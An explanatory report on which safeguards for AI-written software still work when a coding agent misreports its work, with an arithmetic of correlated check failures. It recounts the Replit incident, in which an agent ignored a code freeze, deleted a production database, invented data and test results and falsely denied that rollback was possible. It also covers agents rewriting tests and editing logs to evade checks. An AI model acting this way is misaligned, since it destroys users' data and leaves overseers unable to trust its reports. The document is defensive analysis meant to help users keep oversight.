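# Which safeguards for AI-written software depend on the AI's honesty

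## What does someone who cannot read code have to go on?

Vibe coding means making software by describing it in ordinary language to an AI model, which writes the code. The user looks at the result, asks for changes and looks again. According to Fortune, the model also does much of the design, so the user doesn't need to know programming languages or how software fits together. Experienced programmers work this way to save time, but non-programmers, meaning people who build software with an AI model and could not judge the code by reading it, have no other way to make software.

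Several companies now sell platforms for people who don't code. Harris, in *The top vibe coding tools for 2026*, lists Bolt.new, Lovable, Replit and v0 as tools that turn a written request into an app, and distinguishes them from programmers' tools such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Resident's *The 6 Best AI App Builders in 2026, Ranked* (2026) adds Base44 to the first group.

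People who can't read code protect themselves with a mix of safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent, reveal or limit harm from faulty AI-written software. They give the model rules, ask it to test its work, and keep backups. Only some of these safeguards still work when the model misreports what it has done, and these users will find it hard to tell which.

### From a sentence to a live app

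Suppose a yoga teacher asks a coding agent for a page where students can book a class and get an email reminder. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands by itself to carry out a user's request. The files contain code, which is text in a formal language that a computer follows exactly. The commands make the computer do something directly, such as install a component, start the app or add a table to the database. The database stores the app's records, in her case students, classes and payments. It needs more care than the code because an agent can rewrite lost code from the same request but can't restore lost booking records that way.

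When a command fails, the agent reads the error message and tries something else, sometimes many times, while the teacher watches text scroll past. When it stops, it writes a work report, its own account of what it did and found. It might write that the booking page is finished, reminders are set up and all tests pass. A test is a short program that runs part of the app on an input with a known right answer and checks whether the result matches. A unit test does this for one small piece of the app.

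The teacher then tries the app in a preview window, asks for changes and tries it again. So far she has been working on the development copy, which is for building and experimenting. A button marked "Publish" or "Deploy" puts the app online, and the version her students then use, with their real data in it, is called production. Professional teams keep a separate database for each copy so that a mistake during building can't affect customers' records. Some platforms also offer a scanner, a program separate from the model that searches the code or the running app for known types of flaws, such as a password left where anyone can read it.

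Someone who cannot read code can click through the booking page and see that it loads and that a booking appears on it. She can't tell by clicking whether the booking was saved to the database or only displayed on the screen, whether a student who changes a number in the web address can read someone else's details, or whether the reminders will still go out next month. For all of that, she has to rely on the AI's work report.

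Someone who cannot read code can still find many faults by clicking through the app. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription software businesses, advises beginners to let a platform build their dream app in 15 minutes and then spend an hour pressing everything in it. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he predicts that half the buttons will do nothing and most features will run on made-up data. He worries more about security flaws, which clicking doesn't reveal. He warns that agents cut corners on security without mentioning it, and that a user who doesn't understand security can't tell where.

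### What happened to Lemkin's database

Lemkin's advice comes from a July 2025 episode that became the best-known failure of vibe coding. He set out to build an app on Replit to match startup founders with executives, using SaaStr's own contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company report that described the job as a front end for a database of business contacts, which Lemkin kept on Replit along with everything else.

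Fortune calls him a software engineer. In SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding*, he counts himself among the "business" people but also says he co-founded a software company that grew to $200 million in yearly revenue. So he knew what unit tests and production databases were, unlike most users of these platforms.

The first days went well. In SaaStr's 12 July post, *Vibe coding is the future*, he described building a prototype in a few hours. He particularly praised Replit for doing its own quality checks, with some help from the user, before he pressed "Deploy".

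The agent gave false information before any data disappeared. By the fourth day, according to Gizmodo's *Replit's AI agent wipes company's codebase during vibecoding session*, it was producing fake reports and inventing people, and it had built a second, sham algorithm that made the app seem to work. Lemkin wrote that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with invented data and reports and, worst of all, had lied about a unit test. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates this complaint to 17 July, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates it to 18 July. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also wrongly reported that nearly all the app's systems were working. In a later video, Lemkin also described a database filled with 4,000 fictional people.

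Programmers routinely put made-up records into half-built apps to check that a page displays properly. These records do harm when nobody labels them and the user takes them for real. Lemkin's theory is that the agent tries several times to make a feature work, keeps failing, and then supplies data that makes the feature look finished. He bases this on the behavior he saw, and offers no evidence about what went on in the model.

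He had also ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The order was text in a file called replit.md, which holds standing instructions for the agent. The agent was to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin repeated the order in the conversation, eleven times in capital letters according to SaaStr's account of the incident.

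On 17 or 18 July, with the freeze in force, Lemkin returned to the project and found a message from the agent. It said that the app had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty, so something must have cleared it in between. When Lemkin pressed for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had run a database command itself, without permission, because it "panicked" on seeing the database empty. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes more of the message, in which the agent said it had thought the command was safe because the program that manages the database's structure had reported no changes to make. The records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were lost. At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so the agent could reach the live data from where it was developing the app. Lemkin hadn't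 known that development and production shared a database.

The agent's widely shared confession is odd. Read literally, it means the agent ran the command because the database was already empty, which doesn't explain what emptied it. Perhaps the agent's queries had returned nothing for some other reason, and the command then emptied the database. The confession can't settle this, because it is another of the agent's accounts of its own work. It can't establish that the agent panicked either. A model can produce a plausible sentence about panicking, and nobody has shown that "panic" describes anything that happened inside the agent.

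Lemkin then asked whether he could get the data back. Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent answered that rollback did not cover databases and was impossible in this case, and that all versions of the database had been destroyed. According to heise, it also denied that any automatic backups existed. All of this was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work".

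Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit, but both say the data was recovered. The Stack found that Replit's beginners' documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, so a correct answer was already public. Lemkin asked the agent instead, as most people in his position probably would.

### How far to believe the story

Nearly all of the account comes from Lemkin's posts and from screenshots he chose to publish. The Stack noted that he never released his full prompts or the complete sequence of events, and thought "production" overstated what looked like a quickly built pet project. Heise notes that Lemkin himself called it a demo app, though one with real data in it. The deletion itself is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production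 database. He called this unacceptable and announced that the company had begun to give development and production separate databases.

"Lied" is Lemkin's word, and SaaStr's account puts it in quotation marks. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) reports that he went further in a video, saying the AI had finally admitted that it lied on purpose. An admission made after a good deal of pressing is weak evidence of intent. Masad offered a more ordinary explanation for the statement about rollback, which is that the agent did not have access to the right internal documentation. If so, it filled the gap with a confident guess. The misreported unit test is harder to explain that way, but without the full record, outsiders cannot tell whether it was error, invention or something in between.

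It makes little difference to the user. The sentence on Lemkin's screen was false, but he could not tell that from reading it.

### An instruction, a report and a recovery function

Lemkin leaned on all of these that week, and they did not fare alike.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the platform locked the files or the database while it was in force. When Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds, and he concluded that a platform like Replit offered no way to enforce one. Still, he estimates that adding "no changes without asking" to every prompt cuts unwanted changes by roughly 80 percent, although he doesn't explain how he got the figure. If it is anywhere near right, the rule helps when the risk is a button in the wrong colour, but it is poor protection for the only live copy of a customer list.

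Lemkin was not reading the code, so he relied on the agent's reports about it. The agent built a broken feature and also reported that it was sound. A few days later, Lemkin told Fortune that, with hindsight, the same things would have happened, but he would not have taken the agent's word about the database. He would have challenged it and found out that it was wrong.

Rollback worked because the platform had routinely saved earlier states of the project, and the agent's denial did not affect the saved copies. But according to SaaStr's account, the false statement nearly prevented the recovery. This is plausible, since few people keep trying a function after being told it doesn't work. Because Lemkin had asked the agent about rollback, he went about a day without the use of it. Recovery functions also don't always survive. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in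 Writing*, by lifeof_jer, describes a 2026 case in which an agent deleted a company's production database and the backups stored with it in a single operation that took nine seconds.

One incident doesn't show how often agents misreport their work, and the models behind this one, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, have had several successors. Lemkin went back to Replit and has since built several apps there. But he and everyone else who builds this way still have to decide what to rely on, usually without being able to read the code. That decision depends on which safeguards still work when the model is wrong about its own work.

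## How can you tell whether a safeguard depends on the model's honesty?

A safeguard depends on the model's honesty if it can fail because the model's report on its own work, or its check of that work, is wrong. "Honesty" here covers mistakes as well as lies, because a user who acts on a false report suffers the same harm either way. A safeguard is independent if its result is based on facts that the model does not produce, cannot change and does not relay. Many safeguards are mixed, meaning that an independent fact passes through the model at some step, such as when an agent summarises a scanner's findings.

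Four questions sort most safeguards:

1. Who produces the fact?
2. Who can change it?
3. Who carries it to the user?
4. Who decides whether the check runs?

"The fact" is the evidence, such as a test result or a scanner's finding, that the user relies on to conclude that the app is sound. A safeguard is independent only if "the model" is not the answer to any of the questions. The questions are this report's own synthesis, not an established standard, though engineers and security agencies already draw some of the distinctions behind them.

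### Applying the questions

The yoga teacher worries that one student could read another's details. If she asks the agent whether this can happen, the accuracy of the answer depends on the agent's honesty. She can also test it herself by signing up as two students in separate browsers, booking a class as one, and opening that booking's web address as the other. The agent wrote the app, but what appears in the second browser doesn't depend on what the agent has told her.

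A model may also be able to change a fact it didn't produce. Lemkin's agent left Replit's saved states intact, but the agent in lifeof_jer's account deleted the backups along with the database. Replit has since closed the route Lemkin's agent used to reach live data. According to Replit's *Development and production*, its agent can edit the development database but not the production one, and it sees live records only through a read-only copy.

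Replit gives users two ways to find out which database their published app uses. They can paste a prompt asking the agent to check, or they can open the Database tool, select the production database and look for a record they just created in the live app. The first method relies on the agent's report. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on Replit's forum, a user complains that the agent kept treating development and production as one shared database, even though the user had repeatedly documented the separation for it. The agent's confusion caused trouble during building, but the databases stayed separate because their separation didn't depend on the agent knowing about it.

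Users can easily overlook who decides whether a check runs. An agent told to run the tests after every change may skip them the one time they would have failed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, addresses this with hooks, which are commands that the software around the model runs at fixed moments, such as after each file edit, so the model doesn't have to choose to run them. Lovable's Quick scan, which covers database access rules and components with known flaws, also runs automatically, every time a user publishes. Its Deep scan, which reviews the app's own code, normally runs only when someone starts it. If the user starts it with the button, the decision doesn't depend on the model, but the user has to remember to do it.

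The answers to the four questions shouldn't come from the agent either. Its reply to "can you change my live data?" is another work report, so it also depends on the agent's honesty. The platform's documentation and settings pages are better sources.

### Three ways of depending on the model

Some safeguards depend on the model telling the truth. These include a model's report on its work and an agent's answer to a question about backups, such as the answer that misled Lemkin.

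Other safeguards depend on the model not repeating its own mistake. Suppose the agent never considered that students should see only their own bookings. It leaves that restriction out of the booking page's code and, for the same reason, none of the twenty tests it writes has one student try to open another's booking. The agent truthfully reports that all twenty tests pass, but any student can still read everyone's details by changing a number in the web address.

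Written instructions work only if the model obeys them. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe what they learned at the software consultancy Thoughtworks when they took over a video tool that a non-programmer in marketing had prototyped with AI. They conclude that telling an agent to be safe doesn't enforce safety, because a model can misunderstand or ignore a prompt, and a user who pushes back can talk it out of a restriction. They compare asking for tests in a prompt with setting up the build software to reject code that too few tests cover. They still recommend giving the agent a file of security rules, since it makes secure code more likely, but they also want automatic checks to catch flaws if the agent ignores the file.

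Different kinds of dependence need different fixes, so it helps to know which kind is involved. A platform that shows the teacher the test results directly protects against a false report of those results. The missing test for the second student still has to come from someone who thought of the problem. A better display also can't enforce a code freeze, because that requires the platform to remove the agent's write permission.

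### Error and deceit look the same on the screen

A model that has misread its test results and one that deliberately misreports them could show the teacher the same sentence. With a human contractor, she might notice hesitation or know his reputation. A model can write true and false statements in the same confident tone, and pressing it for an explanation, as Lemkin did, only produces another statement whose truth she can't judge from its tone.

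The user can't sort safeguards by the model's motives, and she doesn't need to. But the cause of a false answer still affects how she can fix it. If the agent lacks information, which was Masad's explanation for the false answer about rollback, giving it the right documentation may fix the problem. Documentation won't help if the model already has the correct information and reports something else.

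Spot checks are also more useful against honest mistakes than against deliberate misreporting. If the teacher checks ten of the agent's claims about things she can see and all ten are true, she has some reason to believe its claims about things she can't see. This holds only if the agent makes mistakes about equally often in both. It may not, since security is hard for her to check and may also be hard for the agent to get right. The inference is much weaker if the agent misreports deliberately, because an agent with something to hide would misreport the things she can't see.

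An agent that merely makes mistakes is unlikely to edit the log of its own commands, but an agent that meant to conceal something might. A user who wants protection against both has to consider what the agent is able to change, not only what it would probably change.

### "The tests pass" in four versions

In the weakest version, the agent writes in its work report that the tests pass, but there may have been no tests. The answer to all four questions is the model.

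Now suppose the agent does run tests it has written. A test program counts the passes and failures, which makes this a better check than before. But the agent decides what to test and when, can rewrite a failing test until it passes, and reports the count itself. A teacher who sees only the closing summary reads the same sentence in both cases, so she can't tell whether the tests were run.

The platform could instead run the agent's tests each time the agent finishes and show the count in its own window. The agent then can't misstate the result or skip the run. But the agent wrote the tests, and it can change them unless the platform locks the test files.

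Whether a check relies on a model can depend on how the platform runs it. Anthropic gives an example of an agent hook that verifies that the tests pass before Claude may stop working. The hook uses another Claude model to inspect the project and return a yes or a no, so the decision still depends on a model's report of the test results. A command hook could instead use a plain script to run the tests and block the agent from stopping if any fail. Anthropic recommends command hooks for production work because agent hooks are still experimental.

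The safeguard is strongest when the platform runs tests that someone other than the agent wrote and that the agent cannot edit, because it then doesn't depend on the model's honesty. A non-programmer usually has to pay someone to write these tests. She could write her expectations in plain words, for example that a thirteenth student can't book a class for twelve, but if the same agent turns that sentence into code, the agent has still written the test. Her sentence helps even then, because the agent no longer chooses what to test.

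An agent that can read the tests can still write code that gives the right answers only for the tested inputs. Researchers who want to know whether code works therefore use hidden tests, which the agent never sees.

### Sorting the common safeguards

| Safeguard | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, such as a code freeze | Honesty-dependent | It works only if the model obeys; nothing blocks the action |
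| Work report | Honesty-dependent | The model produces the fact and carries it |
| Self-review, including "attack your own app" | Honesty-dependent | The model judges the code with the understanding that produced it |
| Self-written tests that the agent runs | Honesty-dependent | The model writes them, runs them and reports the result |
| Self-written tests that the platform runs and displays | Mixed | The count is independent, but the model chose what to test |
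| Another person's tests that the platform runs | Independent | The model has no part in them, provided it can't edit them |
| Review by another model | Mixed | The coding agent doesn't produce the verdict, but a model does |
| Scanner with an agent's summary | Mixed | A separate program finds the flaws, but the model can omit or soften them |
| Scanner that the platform starts and displays | Independent | Fixed checks produce the findings, and the user sees them directly |
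| Approval prompt with the agent's description | Mixed | The platform waits for a click, but the user judges the model's account of the action |
| Approval prompt with the raw command | Independent | The user sees exactly what will run, if she can read it |
| Separate databases | Independent | The platform gives the agent no way to write to live data |
| Access rules that are closed by default | Mixed | The database blocks access until someone opens it, and the agent may do so |
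| Backups within the agent's reach | Mixed | The platform makes the copies, but the agent can delete them |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Independent | The copies survive whatever the agent does or reports |
| Logging in as two different people | Independent | The user makes the check and sees the result |

Review by another model doesn't fit the definitions well. If the platform starts the review and shows the user the verdict, the safeguard depends on the reviewer's honesty instead of the coding agent's. The user still can't check the verdict by reading the code, just as she couldn't check the agent's original report. The reviewer may also overlook the same things as the agent.

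Approval prompts pose a problem specific to non-programmers. Suppose the agent asks for permission to "clean up old booking data", but the actual command would delete the whole bookings table. A programmer who sees the command will refuse. The teacher can't read it, so she'll probably ask the agent what it means, which means relying on the agent's description again. A warning from the platform itself would suit her better. For example, when a new version of an app would change the structure of the live database, Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

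Default access rules belong in the middle of the table because they protect the user from an agent that forgets about access, but not from one that decides to grant it. Supabase (2026), a company that hosts databases, used to make every new table in an app's main area reachable over the internet through an automatic interface, and expected developers to add restrictions as they went. The company explains that this made sense when a person reviewed each change, but agents now create many tables that nobody reviews. Since late May it has been changing the default for new projects so that a table stays unreachable until someone grants access, and the change is due to reach existing projects on 30 October 2026. The database enforces this no matter who or what created the table. When a grant is missing, the error message includes the command to add it, so that agents can fix the problem by themselves.

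An independent check can also be narrow. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), recorded by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes weak access rules that let outsiders who haven't logged in read or alter the databases of sites built with Lovable. Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer is responsible for protecting their app's data. The yoga teacher could log in as two students to check whether the app's pages show one student's bookings to the other. That test might miss a flaw like this one, which lets an attacker bypass the pages and query the database directly.

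The closest published classification is in Böckeler (2026), *Harness engineering for coding agent users*. She divides controls over coding agents into computational ones, such as tests and code-checking programs, which run the same way every time, and inferential ones, such as AI code review, which rely on a model's judgment. She lists tests as computational and describes the results of such controls as reliable. But she also warns that people who let agents work with little supervision put "a lot of faith" in AI-generated tests, and a diagram in the article marks the test suite as a mix of both kinds. A test that a model writes for its own code can run the same way every time and still check the wrong thing, so one has to ask who wrote the test as well as how it runs.

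Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a distinction similar to Böckeler's. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* quotes the agency on using fixed rules to limit what code can do "rather than expecting an AI to limit another AI". But the agency's list of recommended safeguards, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, includes AI-powered code review alongside those rule-based limits. Both may be worth having, but the list doesn't show that they fail for different reasons.

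### Making a mixed safeguard independent

Often the check can stay the same, and only who runs it, or who stores or displays its result, has to change.

The easiest change is usually to have something other than the agent run the check. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a scan that the platform runs before publishing. With one setting switched on, a critical finding blocks publication until someone resolves or dismisses it, so the agent can't skip the scan or explain away the result. When the agent says it has fixed a flaw, a user can rerun the scan to check. Agents also install ready-made components called packages, and Replit blocks those known to be malicious before they download.

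A check that runs automatically can still depend on the model's choices. Anthropic shows how to protect sensitive files with a hook that inspects every use of Claude's file-editing tools. But Claude can also change a file by running an ordinary system command, which this hook doesn't inspect. The model's choice of tool therefore determines whether the check runs, even if the model has an innocent reason for that choice. Anthropic suggests covering those commands too, or scanning all the files at the end of each turn.

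When a safeguard produces a record, it matters where that record is stored. One of Anthropic's examples is a hook that writes each command Claude runs to a log file. The log is much better evidence than Claude's recollection of what it ran, but it sits on the same computer, where the agent may be able to edit it. Another hook can send the same record to a web service. If that service runs elsewhere and the agent has no password for it, the agent can't edit the record. The hooks themselves also need to be protected from the agent's edits. A user can ask Claude to write or change them, which is convenient for someone who can't code, but it means the agent may be writing the safeguard that is supposed to check it.

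The display is the easiest part for a non-programmer to change. If she asks Lovable in the chat to review her app's security, the scans run and the agent explains what they found. She can instead read the findings on a page that Lovable's *Security view* describes. It shows each finding with a severity label, a plain-language account of what could happen, and the place in the code. It also records who chose to ignore a finding and why. She can still ask the agent to explain a finding, and with the list in front of her, she'll notice if the explanation leaves one out.

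Some safeguards include a model's judgment on purpose, because scanners flag code that turns out to be harmless and someone has to assess what they find. Replit's *Agent security scans* says that conventional scanning programs search the code, and a security agent then evaluates the findings based on what the app does before writing the report. The user therefore reads findings that a model has already assessed.

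OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) gives a worked example of limiting that kind of dependence without removing it. Two scanners examine five files from deliberately vulnerable projects. A managing agent assigns each possible flaw to a specialist agent, and another agent then judges it confirmed, not actionable or in need of review. Ordinary code stops the process if a scanner missed a file or if any possible flaw went unreviewed, and it checks each finding against the original source. If any agent names a missing fact that could change the verdict, the code keeps the flaw marked for review, and no later agent can clear it. In the saved run, one possible flaw was that the app did not itself verify the signatures on login tokens. It asked another service to verify them, but that service's code was not among the files, so the case stayed open. The judgment itself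 still depends on the models. If they all found a real flaw harmless and saw no missing facts, it would not go forward for repair, although it would remain in the table of results for a person to notice.

### Isn't it all a matter of degree?

Almost none of the safeguards in the table's "independent" rows are wholly independent of the model. An agent that can't take an action itself may still persuade someone else to take it. Replit's agent can't write to the live database, but its changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes. The user has to approve those changes, and may ask the agent whether to do so. In one incident that Koul and colleagues describe, the AI recommended making a store of unreleased brand material public and, when challenged, replied that every company does this. The decision was the user's, and the AI proposed something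 safer only after the user firmly refused.

So dependence comes in degrees, and the label "mixed" covers a wide range of them. Counting the answers doesn't measure the degree either. A scanner whose findings reach the user only through the agent may protect her better or worse than tests that the agent wrote but the platform runs and displays, depending on how often the agent misreports findings and how often it repeats its mistakes in the tests.

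A non-programmer doesn't know those rates, and they may change with the next model or the next kind of task. But she can usually find out who runs a scan and where its results appear. She always needs to know how good a safeguard is, but she needs to know the model's error rate only if the model has some part in the safeguard.

A safeguard that depends on the model's honesty can sometimes be better than an independent one. For example, an instruction that a model nearly always follows may prevent more harm than a scanner that misses half the flaws. But a safeguard that depends on honesty tends to fail when the model has already gone wrong, which is when the user most needs it. Having five such safeguards may then give little more protection than having one.

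## Why do several checks by the same model add up to less than they seem?

Suppose the yoga teacher's app contains 100 flaws. She asks the agent to review its own code, and the review misses 20 of them. She asks again, and the second review also misses 20 percent of real flaws. If it overlooks exactly the same flaws as the first, all 20 remain, and she is more confident even though the code is no better. For only four to remain, as she might expect, the second review would have to catch 80 percent of the flaws that the first one missed.

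Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. When two checks miss the same flaws more often than they would by chance, their failures are correlated, and multiplying their miss rates understates how often both miss a flaw.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Let *a* be the miss rate of one check and *b* the miss rate of another. For each check, score a flaw 1 if the check misses it and 0 if the check catches it. The average scores are then *a* and *b*. Multiply a flaw's two scores together and the product is 1 only if both checks miss it, so the average product is the share of flaws that both miss. Statisticians call the difference between this share and *ab* the covariance, which gives:

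share that both miss = ab + covariance

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use this equation for two programs that fail on the same inputs. A covariance is hard to interpret because its possible size depends on *a* and *b*. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)), turns it into the correlation *r*. This is 0 if the checks miss flaws independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The equation becomes:

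share that both miss = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

If two checks each miss 20 percent of flaws and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both will miss 4 percent of flaws. At r = 0.5 both miss 12 percent, three times as many, and at r = 1 both miss 20 percent.

The correlation *r* can reach 1 only if the two checks have equal miss rates. If one check misses 10 percent of flaws and the other misses 30 percent, at most 10 percent can get past both, so *r* can't exceed about 0.51. The correlation can also be negative, since two checks that each miss 20 percent could miss entirely different flaws, and then none would get past both.

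The teacher can't calculate *r* for her app because she doesn't have a complete list of its flaws. But there is a general reason to expect *r* to be above zero.

### Some flaws are hard for every check

Two checks can fail together even if neither influences the other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write versions of the same program and a majority vote among the versions' outputs decides the result. Their mathematics was developed for programs that fail on the same inputs, but it also fits checks that miss the same flaws.

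Take one particular flaw, and let θ be the probability that a check misses it. Two separate checks both miss it with probability θ². For that one flaw, the checks are independent. The share of all flaws that both checks miss is the average of θ² over the flaws, and this equals:

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much θ differs from flaw to flaw, and it is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Otherwise it is positive, and two checks will both miss a flaw more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected from independent coins.

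The effect can be much larger. Suppose 90 percent of flaws are easy to find, as passwords left in the code might be, and a check misses each of them with probability 0.1. The other 10 percent are hard, as missing rules about who may see what might be, and the check misses each of them with probability 0.9. One check then misses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent of flaws. If two checks were independent, they would together miss 18 percent of 18 percent, or 3.2 percent. They actually miss 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 9 percent.

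Repeated checks by the same model add up to less than they seem because the first check catches most of the easy flaws but few of the hard ones, so half of the flaws that remain are hard. The second check misses half of the remaining flaws, although it would miss only 18 percent of a fresh set. A third check would leave 7.4 percent of the original flaws, and even ten checks would leave about 3.5 percent.

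These figures assume that the user acts on a flaw if any check reports it. A majority vote does worse. If she asks for three reviews and ignores any flaw that only one of them mentions, 12.2 percent of flaws get through. More reviews would bring this down towards 10 percent but not below it, because most of them would miss the hard flaws every time. Eckhardt and Lee found the same kind of limit when several versions of a program vote, and they found cases where adding versions made the system less reliable.

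The correlation of 0.39 in the example isn't enough to work out how much a third check would add. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture joint failure, so they worked with the whole spread of difficulty. They had no measurements of that spread, so they assumed one they thought reasonable. With it, a voting system needed seventeen versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

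### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the specification with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and each got a different 200 so that a common set wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run several million cases.

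The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results when the program's arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at one university had no contact with those at the other, yet the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all occurred at both. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer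 is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the ones that many people make.

The experiment started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment's conclusions. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote them as blaming a casual programming process and inadequate testing. The critics pointed to a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams used a stricter process. Testers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

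Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was a mistake, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. In their own experiment, faults in quite unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused such shared failures, which the Los Angeles study hadn't tested for. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs were nearly the same. They cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, with Kelly on the team, that had again found dependent failures.

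That account comes from one side of the dispute, but it is the stronger one on the narrow question, because the critics conjectured that a better process would bring independence and nobody had tested this on their programs. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The wider subject stayed open for longer, and *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Lyu, Cai and Vouk, still called the correlation of faults a "debatable topic".

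Extra versions still help. In Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on average 700 times per million inputs, and three programs with a vote failed 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, and students writing a few hundred lines of radar code in the 1980s are very different from a coding agent reviewing a booking page. Still, the students had different educations and experience, while two runs of the same model differ only in their input and in the random sampling of their output. The runs' mistakes therefore probably overlap at least as much as the students' did.

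### A check that finds different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version came from the same kind of process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own θ for each flaw. The share of flaws that both miss is the product of the two averages plus the covariance between the two sets of θ. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when one method tends to catch the flaws that the other tends to miss.

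The check in the earlier example misses 18 percent of flaws overall and 90 percent of the hard ones. A second check that works differently might also miss 18 percent overall, but only 10 percent of those hard flaws and about 19 percent of the rest. Together, the two would miss 2.6 percent of flaws. Two checks of the original kind would miss 9 percent, and two independent checks would miss 3.2 percent.

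Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation between checks in a real system, and they expect different methods to share some difficulties. Nobody should therefore count on a combination of checks doing better than it would if they were independent. But a different check can be worth adding even if it is worse on its own than the original. Suppose it misses 30 percent of both hard and easy flaws. Adding it to the original check reduces the share of flaws missed to 5.4 percent, while repeating the original reduces it only to 9 percent. The different check does better than the repeat as long as it misses less than half of the flaws, because the repeat misses half of those that reach it.

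A second method can be so much less reliable than the first that using the first one twice would work better, however different the two are. To choose well, developers need to know what each method tends to miss, and Littlewood and colleagues note that they seldom do.

### What if the model misreports everything?

All these calculations assume that each check is a genuine attempt to find flaws. But a single cause can make a model misreport everywhere, so that all its checks come back clean whatever the code is like. The model might be doing this deliberately, or it might have read the output of an old test run and relied on it for the rest of the session.

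The following figures are invented. Say that the model misreports everywhere with probability 1 percent. In the other 99 percent of cases, each of its checks misses 10 percent of flaws, and the checks are independent of each other. That last assumption is generous, given everything above. The share of flaws that gets through *n* checks is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ

One check lets 10.9 percent through, two let 1.99 percent through and three let 1.1 percent through. Adding more checks never brings the share below 1 percent. The right-hand column of the table shows the shares if the model were just as likely to misreport but did so independently for each check.

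| Checks by the model | Misreporting affects all checks at once | Misreporting affects each check separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.19% |
| 3 | 1.10% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 1.01% | 0.01% |

Someone who looked at one check at a time couldn't tell the two columns apart. The shared cause creates the lower limit, which would remain even if the model never made an honest mistake.

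*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes the same problem with emergency cooling pumps. If there is a 10 percent chance of conditions in which every pump of one type fails, and the pumps always work otherwise, a second pump of that type doesn't reduce the risk. Engineers often express such a risk as a β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood cites work on hardware in which some data supported values between 0.07 and 0.4. In the invented example, misreporting accounts for 1 of the 10.9 percentage points that a single check misses, which gives a β-factor of about 0.09. That is near the low end of the range, so even a modest assumption can produce a limit that matters.

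An outside check, such as a scanner that the platform runs and displays, can help more than another check by the model, even if it misses more flaws. If the scanner misses 30 percent of flaws, three times as many as one of the model's honest checks, it still cuts the 1.99 percent to 0.6 percent, while a third check by the model cuts it only to 1.1 percent. This assumes that the scanner's misses are independent of the model's. If neither can detect missing access rules, for example, the scanner will remove far fewer of the remaining flaws.

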